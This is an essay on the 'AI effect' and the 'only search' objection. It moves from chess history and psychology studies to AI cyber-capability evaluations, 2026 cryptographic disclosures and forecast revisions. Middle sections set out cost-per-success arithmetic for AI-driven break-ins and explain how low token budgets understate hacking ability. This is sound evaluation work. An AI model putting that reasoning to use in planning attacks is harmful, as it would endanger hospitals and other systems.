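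Chess programmers disappointed McCarthy. In a 1997 review of a book about Deep Blue, he wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race. They would have learned a little science and produced very fast flies. Early chess programs had searched selectively, as people do. McCarthy thought programs would need this ability for problems harder than chess, but programmers had dropped it, "substituting computer power for thought".

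The "only search" objection predates Deep Blue's victory. In a draft from May 1989, McCarthy (1989) complained that chess programming was turning into a sport and a business. He wrote that Deep Thought had beaten its first grandmaster with "millions of times" as much computation as the grandmaster used.

Once chess programs had reached master level without the flexible general patterns he had expected them to need, he stopped treating strong play as a sign that a program had such patterns. He wanted the same thing from AI throughout, but he changed his belief about how much he could learn from a chess result.

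All three men are famous, and people remember their remarks for being striking. Three cases cannot show how often people change their standards for intelligence, or whether people who never write about AI do so too.

### What reading about AI does

The psychologists Benoît Monin and Erik Santoro, then both at Stanford University, began to study the question after AlphaGo's victories, when they noticed that people discussing the news seemed defensive and turned the conversation to what AI could not yet do. In 2023 they published five studies with a total of 5,111 participants.

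According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), Monin and Santoro listed 20 human attributes. Ten were things AI can also do to some degree, such as using logic and language, remembering things and recognising faces. The other ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs, being moral and feeling love. To check the division, they had 200 people rate how capable humans and AI were of each. The ratings for humans and AI were close for the first ten and far apart for the other ten.

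About 800 other people took part in the main experiment. Half read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and half read about the remarkable attributes of trees. Everyone then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes.

One later experiment tested whether the effect came from thinking of any non-human thing in human terms, and another tested whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last experiment, the researchers merely mentioned that AI was advancing. Monin told Simmons that the ratings rose every time.

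Monin and Santoro also call their result the AI effect, but it differs from what McCorduck and Tesler described. McCorduck and Tesler would expect people to downgrade logic and language as machines acquired them, and Monin and Santoro expected this too. But in their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report that participants did not see the attributes humans share with machines as less essential. Participants raised their opinion of love and humour, and their opinion of logic did not change.

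These participants did not do what critics do when they say that chess no longer counts. The experiments also asked about what is essential to being human, which is a different question from what takes intelligence. People can think that love matters more to humanity than logic does and still believe that a machine that reasons well is intelligent.

The downgrade may be missing because the AI effect is supposed to begin when a machine has an ability, and participants in the first survey still rated humans above AI on all 20 attributes, including doing computations. They also took part before ChatGPT made language models familiar. The experiment would be worth repeating, since it might give a different result now that AI systems prove famous theorems.

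### The criteria that researchers chose

People who build or study AI systems might be more tempted than the public to choose criteria that machines fail. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025, most of them academics in fields such as language processing, machine learning and neuroscience. Respondents ticked the criteria relevant to their own idea of intelligence, and then those that they thought current language models lacked:

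| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Problem solving in a familiar domain | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

These researchers' choices were the opposite of what Tesler's line would predict. Fewer than a quarter chose embodiment, which would have been an obvious criterion for excluding machines because a language model has no body. Three quarters chose problem solving, even though it and achieving set goals were the criteria that language models came closest to meeting.

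In one survey, only 29 percent of respondents agreed that current systems were intelligent. Researchers whose goal was to build intelligent systems were more likely to agree, so people's aims may make them more or less willing to call a system intelligent. A single survey cannot show whether standards have changed over time, and group percentages cannot rule out that some individuals chose their criteria to suit their conclusions.

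The survey is useful mainly because these researchers stated their criteria before the mathematical results of 2026, so nobody can accuse them of inventing a requirement in response. Højer and colleagues could ask them the same questions again. Those who chose reasoning in 2024 will have kept to their standard if they now call the systems intelligent, and will have changed it if they agree that models reason but say that intelligence never depended on reasoning.

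### Does seeing the mechanism break the spell?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they often see it as "just computation". McDermott made a similar remark about grandmasters, and Kasparov's essay reads like an example. If Brooks and McDermott are right, "it is only search" persuades people partly because any explanation of a machine makes it less impressive.

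Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025) that people who knew less about AI were typically more willing to use it. They were also more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seems to need human qualities. Differences in how capable people thought AI was did not explain their greater willingness. The finding does not show that knowing more about AI makes people think a machine can do less. The research also compared people who already differed in how much they knew, and they may have differed in other ways.

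People can know how a program works and still have the impression that it has a mind. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) argues that people cannot switch this impression off at will, and cites older research in which people responded socially to computers that they knew were machines. Hofstadter called the tendency to see mental abilities in even simple programs the "ELIZA effect", after Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, *Method, Mind, and Morality*, 2026). The AI effect is the opposite error, and the same person can make both, for example by confiding in a chatbot in the evening and calling it autocomplete the next day.

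In one experiment, showing a machine's inner workings made it look cleverer. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes a study in which people watched videos of three robots carrying food to stranded space explorers across a field of lava and rolling boulders. The robots behaved identically and differed only in how they "thought out loud". One gave reasons in plain English, one described its actions without reasons, and one displayed a row of unlabelled numbers. These numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each available action was, much like the scores a chess program gives to its possible moves.

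Participants with a background in AI found the robot with the numbers hardest to understand, but judged it more intelligent. One said that maths had "an aura of intelligence". People without that background also thought the robot must be clever, because they could not follow it.

This robot is probably the closest any experiment has come to showing people a machine scoring its options, and the result contradicts the simple idea that exposing a machine's mechanism makes it look stupid. But the participants did not know what the numbers meant. Someone who hears that a machine tries moves and keeps the best one understands the process, or thinks they do, and that may be why the description makes the machine seem less intelligent. The study did not include a robot with labelled scores, which would have tested this.

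Reasoning models now show users their intermediate steps, or summaries of them. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this encourages people to believe that the model understands, because the steps look like human deliberation. It warns that users may then assume that a model that does well at a narrow task is competent at much else. Critics make the opposite mistake when they conclude that a model will fail at other tasks because it searches. The paper reports no experiment of its own.

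Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, did test something similar by randomly assigning 270 Reddit users in the United States to see different versions of an AI assistant beside a post. Some versions included a panel that briefly explained the assistant's output, but it did not reliably raise ratings of the assistant's intelligence. This result doesn't refute Lack and colleagues, because a short rationale is much less impressive than pages of visible reasoning, but it shows that their conclusion needs testing.

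People who thought the assistant could do more kinds of task also rated it more intelligent. This correlation suggests that they treat breadth as a sign of intelligence, as McDermott did. In the experiment, though, showing people three functions instead of one made the assistant seem more versatile but did not reliably make it seem more intelligent.

### What a word can do

Critics usually say "search" without demonstrating the mechanism, so the effect of the word itself is worth measuring. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) tested whether a system's name affects how people judge it. In their first experiment, 397 people rated a system knowing only its name. The ten names included "algorithm", "computer program", "robot", "artificial intelligence" and "sophisticated statistical model". In the second, 622 people read descriptions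 of decisions at work, such as hiring and scheduling, in which only the system's name varied. The name changed how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it.

A description of a system's nature can affect how people judge it more than its name does. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat and Manoli (2025) ran four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing the AI as sentient raised people's estimates of its mind, including its capacity for both thought and emotion, more than describing it as autonomous did.

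Wording does not always matter, though. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) had 954 people choose between pairs of fictional products, one described in human terms, as something that might "know" or "decide", and the other in mechanical terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the one that sounded human. The kind of product seemed to matter more than the wording.

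No published experiment appears to have varied whether a result is described as "search" or "brute force". The studies above make it plausible that such a label lowers people's opinion of a result, but none measured that, and most measured trust, which is different from judged intelligence. A proper test would show everyone the same solution to a hard problem. Some people would learn only that a machine had found it, and others that the machine had first tried 650 ideas that failed. Two more groups would hear the same two accounts of a human mathematician. If the 650 failures reduced the credit given to the machine but made the mathematician look persistent, that would be a double standard. If they reduced the credit equally, people would be applying the same view of search to both.

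### When it is right to drop a test

A changed standard can be an improvement. After Weizenbaum's short program charmed its users, it was sensible to conclude that a few minutes of pleasant conversation are poor evidence of understanding, and hardly anyone calls that moving the goalposts. Hofstadter could say the same about chess, because Deep Blue's builders showed that a program can win at the game without being able to do anything else.

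Probability makes the point more exact. Let $G$ mean that a machine has general intelligence and $T$ that it beats the best chess players. The odds on $G$ after seeing $T$ are

$$\frac{P(G\mid T)}{P(\text{not }G\mid T)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(T\mid G)}{P(T\mid \text{not }G)}$$

Suppose that someone in 1979 gave a future machine a 10 percent chance of having general intelligence. He thought that a generally intelligent machine would win at chess 90 percent of the time, and any other machine 1 percent of the time. A win would then be 90 times as likely if the machine had general intelligence, so it would raise his estimate from 10 to 91 percent. Now suppose he learns that a fast machine without general intelligence can also win 90 percent of the time. A win is now equally likely either way, so it leaves his estimate at 10 percent. He has learned that chess is a bad test for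 general intelligence, without changing what he means by the term.

Someone who dismisses Deep Blue's chess as "only search" can still admire Kasparov without being inconsistent. No person can calculate as fast as Deep Blue, so a person who plays like a champion must be choosing moves some other way.

This defence depends on knowing independently that the machine lacks general intelligence. That was easy to know about Deep Blue, which plainly did nothing but play chess. The defence fails if the critic's only reason for denying that the machine is intelligent is that it searched. The critic would then be arguing that the machine is not intelligent because the task doesn't require intelligence, and that the task doesn't require intelligence because an unintelligent machine did it. Someone could use the same circular argument to deny that any task a machine performs requires intelligence.

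A critic can avoid this circular reasoning by stating, before a machine takes the next test, what the task is, what result would count as a pass, and what the critic would then conclude. McCarthy partly did this in *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989), which proposed new forms of competition eight years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. His ideas from 1988 included a standard set of positions for comparing how far ahead different programs had to look. That was a fair test of his complaint, because a program with a better understanding of chess should not need to search as much.

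Neural networks have since done very well by that measure. The Leela network plays strong chess after evaluating a position just once, so it examines fewer positions than any human master. McCarthy, who died in 2011, might have replied that he wanted methods useful beyond chess, and there is no evidence yet that a network trained only on chess has any. But someone who had publicly adopted only his measure would now have to admit that a machine had passed.

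Someone who keeps proposing new tests of intelligence also needs to say what would end the series. François Chollet, who has released three versions of ARC-AGI and could be accused of moving the goalposts, did so when he discussed o3's results in December 2024. He said general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. People can dispute this definition and still check whether he keeps to it.

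Some standards cannot be tested. If a person used to cite chess and now cites love or spirituality, no performance could show that a machine meets his new standard. He may be honestly describing what he values in people, much as many mathematicians value understanding above proofs. But he is no longer making a claim about intelligence, and neither the machine's successes nor its failures would be evidence for or against his new position.

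## How the objection affects warnings about new capabilities

A bank warned that an AI model can break into its computers needs to know how often the model succeeds, what each attempt costs, how many attempts an attacker can make, and how easily the attacker can tell which one worked. It doesn't need to decide whether the model is intelligent, so the status claim has no bearing on the warning. The mechanism claim may well be true, but it shouldn't reassure the bank much, because brute force finds real flaws. Security researchers have used it for decades, with programs called fuzzers that feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash.

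### What one success costs

Suppose a model finds a working attack in 1 percent of its attempts, each attempt costs $20, and a computer can check the results for almost nothing. On average, one success takes 100 attempts and costs $2,000. An attacker who wants a 95 percent chance of at least one success would need about 300 attempts, which would cost $6,000.

Now suppose an expert needs a day to check each candidate. The model costs the same to run, but each success also takes about 100 expert days. At $1,000 a day, the total cost per success rises from $2,000 to $102,000.

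In general, if an attempt costs $a$, a check costs $v$ and the success rate is $p$, then the average cost of a success is

$$\frac{a+v}{p}$$

If the price of an attempt falls from $20 to $2, a success costs only $200 with automatic checking, but still more than $100,000 with the expert. "It only tries many things" is therefore a reasonable ground for calm when an expert must check every candidate, but closer to a reason for concern when checking is automatic, because the attack then gets cheaper as computing does.

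It is easy to check whether a break-in has worked, since the attacker either gets in or does not. Failed attempts on a live system may set off alarms, though, so an attacker can search much more freely with a private copy of the software. The search also needs to succeed only once, because anyone who has the result can then use it without repeating the failures.

### How evaluators count attempts

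Researchers who test AI models for dangerous abilities must decide how many tries to allow. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), which tested AI agents on 104 hacking challenges, reports pass@1, pass@k and a "reliable" score, which counts the challenges an agent solved in both of two runs. Pass@k is the best guide to what an attacker with time to retry could do. A company that wants to sell an automated security tester would learn more from the reliable score.

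The main comparisons also had a spending limit of $0.75 per challenge. Limits like this keep tests affordable, but they make failures hard to interpret, because an agent that failed might have succeeded with a larger budget.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, worked with the security company Irregular to find out how much such limits understate what models can do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could benefit from 10 to 50 times more tokens than testers usually allow. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at the higher limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

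Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. Steady gains took exponentially more computation, as they did in chess, where searching extra plies was enough to beat the world champion.

Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, at several different spending limits. Suppose an agent succeeds 1 percent of the time with a limit of $1, 20 percent with $10 and 25 percent with $50. If every run uses its whole budget, a success costs $100 at the $1 limit, $50 at the $10 limit and $200 at the $50 limit. Very short runs almost never succeed, and in very long runs most of the money is spent after the agent is already stuck. AISI and Irregular found the same pattern on their difficult tasks, with cost per success falling and then rising as the limit increased. A tester who measured only the shortest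 runs would overestimate the cost of an attack.

In *Metrics of model ability* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes two other ways to report results. A tester can raise the budget until the score levels off and report that score, or choose a score in advance and report the smallest budget that reaches it. However, some models' scores never level off, and some models never reach the chosen score at any budget. Publishing the whole curve of score against budget avoids both problems.

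### A case where the budget changed the conclusion

One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", is a practice network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the test with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that AI could not carry out the whole attack, because some models could do so with a larger budget.

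The token budget also affects estimates of the longest task a model can handle. AISI measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For the leading models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, since AISI says the longest of its narrow hacking tasks is 12 hours.

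Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated rate of progress was about 60 percent higher with the larger budget. AISI also cites MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. Using up to a billion tokens, a recent model made progress that earlier models could not, on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks.

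Anyone deciding whether to release a model, or how quickly to repair a hospital's network, needs to know that the attack succeeds and that a run costs tens of dollars rather than millions. A critic could say that these results prove the objection, since the models did better with more attempts, but that is again a claim about the mechanism.

Extra computation does not always help. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares leading models on seven sets of tasks. Almost doubling the usual limit added 0.3 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. Raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million tokens also added about 0.3 points on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added almost 12 points, but that experiment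 used only 12 of the problems.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, letting a model submit more answers raised its score by 25.2 points on average if the testers told it whether each answer was right. Without that feedback, the gain was 9.3 points.

Even the smaller gain is generous, because a model got credit if any of its answers was right, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores without feedback fell on most of the tests, with the largest drop on HealthBench. Counting any right answer makes sense for a warning about hacking, since an attacker can tell when an attack has worked. It would be a poor guide to medical advice, because a correct diagnosis doesn't help a patient if the model then withdraws it.

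*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint testing exercise in which a model often ran out of tokens, especially on a set of hacking tasks called CyBench. The testers raised the token limit, but the model succeeded no more often, so they could rule out the limit as the reason for its failures.

### When the price is a reason for calm

METR has also compared the cost of AI and human research, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1 percent of extra speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then spent up to $10,000 running six AI models on the same problem, starting from a March 2026 record, and the models made only small contributions.

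These figures were a good reason to worry less that AI agents could already do this kind of research cheaply. They provide little evidence about later models, and METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. But the comparison was informative because it put a price on the results, which the objection "it is only search" would not have done.

Two of the contest's most active contributors described their own search to METR, and most of their time had gone into ideas that failed. METR rightly included those failures in the cost of the human work, and a fair price for an AI's success has to include its failures too.

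### Replies to security warnings

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), their open letter was mainly about AI making advanced hacking cheaper and available to more attackers, which threatened hospitals, water treatment plants and other essential services. That argument would hold even if every attack came from brute force.

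There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of anyone dismissing software flaws found by an AI as "only brute force" or "only pattern matching". People who use fuzzers professionally may not consider "brute force" much of a criticism. The clearest example of the objection influencing an institution is still Lighthill's effect on British research funding, which did not involve a security warning.

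Case reports cannot show how often the objection misleads people. That would require a count of all the warnings that people answered with the objection, including those that turned out to be exaggerated, and nobody has made one.

The documented arguments about AI and cryptography have been about scope and checking. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced two attacks that its researchers had found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other was a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much safety margin the full cipher has.

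Anthropic called the two attacks substantial advances but said they did not affect any system in use. Their limited scope was a good reason for the public not to worry, and it would have been just as good a reason if a person had found the attacks with pencil and paper.

In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explained why the HAWK result was much easier to check than the AES result. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed, which nobody can confirm just by running it. A formal proof in Lean could help, but an expert would still have to check that the theorem is stated correctly. Readers therefore have a sensible reason to accept one AI result faster than another.

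### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

In a more serious joint announcement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that the US standards agency NIST chose to resist quantum computers.

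They named no algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They also now plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The government had already issued its warning on 2 December. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the most sensitive US government networks, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said jointly that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could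 be true if the danger is real but will take time to reach most people. Outsiders cannot confirm this while the details are secret.

The companies supported the government's call for a faster move to the post-quantum standards. They explained in their statement that these standards rely on different mathematical principles, which do not share the weaknesses.

The warnings still caused alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting messages that rattled markets, after which officials and the two companies tried to calm people down. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse was imminent, but noted that they still recommended moving faster to the new standards.

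Few people know how the models found these weaknesses. They may have tried thousands of approaches or had one very good idea. Either way, the weaknesses in the mathematics are real, and an attacker who learned of them would not have to repeat the search. The effort needed to find them matters mainly for predicting who else might. Two companies found them separately, which suggests that others with similar models could too, and the companies say in their statement that American labs are not the only ones.

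Outsiders still lack most of the information they need to judge the danger, including what it costs to attack a real system with these findings, how long an attack takes and which systems are vulnerable. It is worth pressing the companies and governments on these questions, even if the answers have to wait until organisations have changed their systems.

### Forecasters who changed their dates

Some warnings give a date for advances in AI generally and do not describe a particular ability. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In it, AI takes over all coding in 2027 and becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, within the same year.

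On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly in response to a report by METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent under even their most aggressive model.

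Their forecast concerns AI systems so good at research that a company would rather have them alone than the best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected this sooner than anyone else in the group, had given it a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. In November all the authors thought it would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

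They checked the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in the quality of AI systems' research judgement gave 2027, and extending companies' own reports of how much AI helps their staff gave the middle of 2028. They warned that the companies' reports may be too optimistic. They also said that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. Their main evidence came from a single company.

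Nine days later, *I was seriously wrong* (Croxton, 2026, in Defense One) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The concern was again that AI is speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop.

This reasoning does not depend on whether AI systems search. If a model improves the next model by testing 1,000 ideas and keeping three, research still gets faster, provided the tests don't take too much time or computing power. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of their earlier error in their model's settings and structure, and did not blame anyone for dismissing AI as search.

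Forecasts of fast progress have also overestimated its pace. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on their quantitative predictions was about 65 percent as fast as in their *AI 2027* scenario. By July, further data had raised the estimate to about 75 percent. A reader who expected *AI 2027*'s numbers to arrive late would have been right. The November update put AI's effect on research five months ahead of the scenario, which is compatible with the earlier result because it measures something different.

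The authors had also changed their forecasts before. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had expected slower progress from the start, records that three of them drifted towards its later dates during 2025 and that two moved back towards earlier ones in early 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. These frequent revisions show that the group is paying attention to evidence, but it will probably change its dates again.

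Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many people's forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, as did Todd. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a reader should have expected it in six to 18.

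Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the November revisions went in the right direction, but that many people should have made them months earlier and some were now overreacting. He gave a somewhat below 50 percent chance that AI researchers of the kind Lifland and colleagues describe would arrive in 2027. He argued that a good plan has to work whether they arrive that year or take longer.
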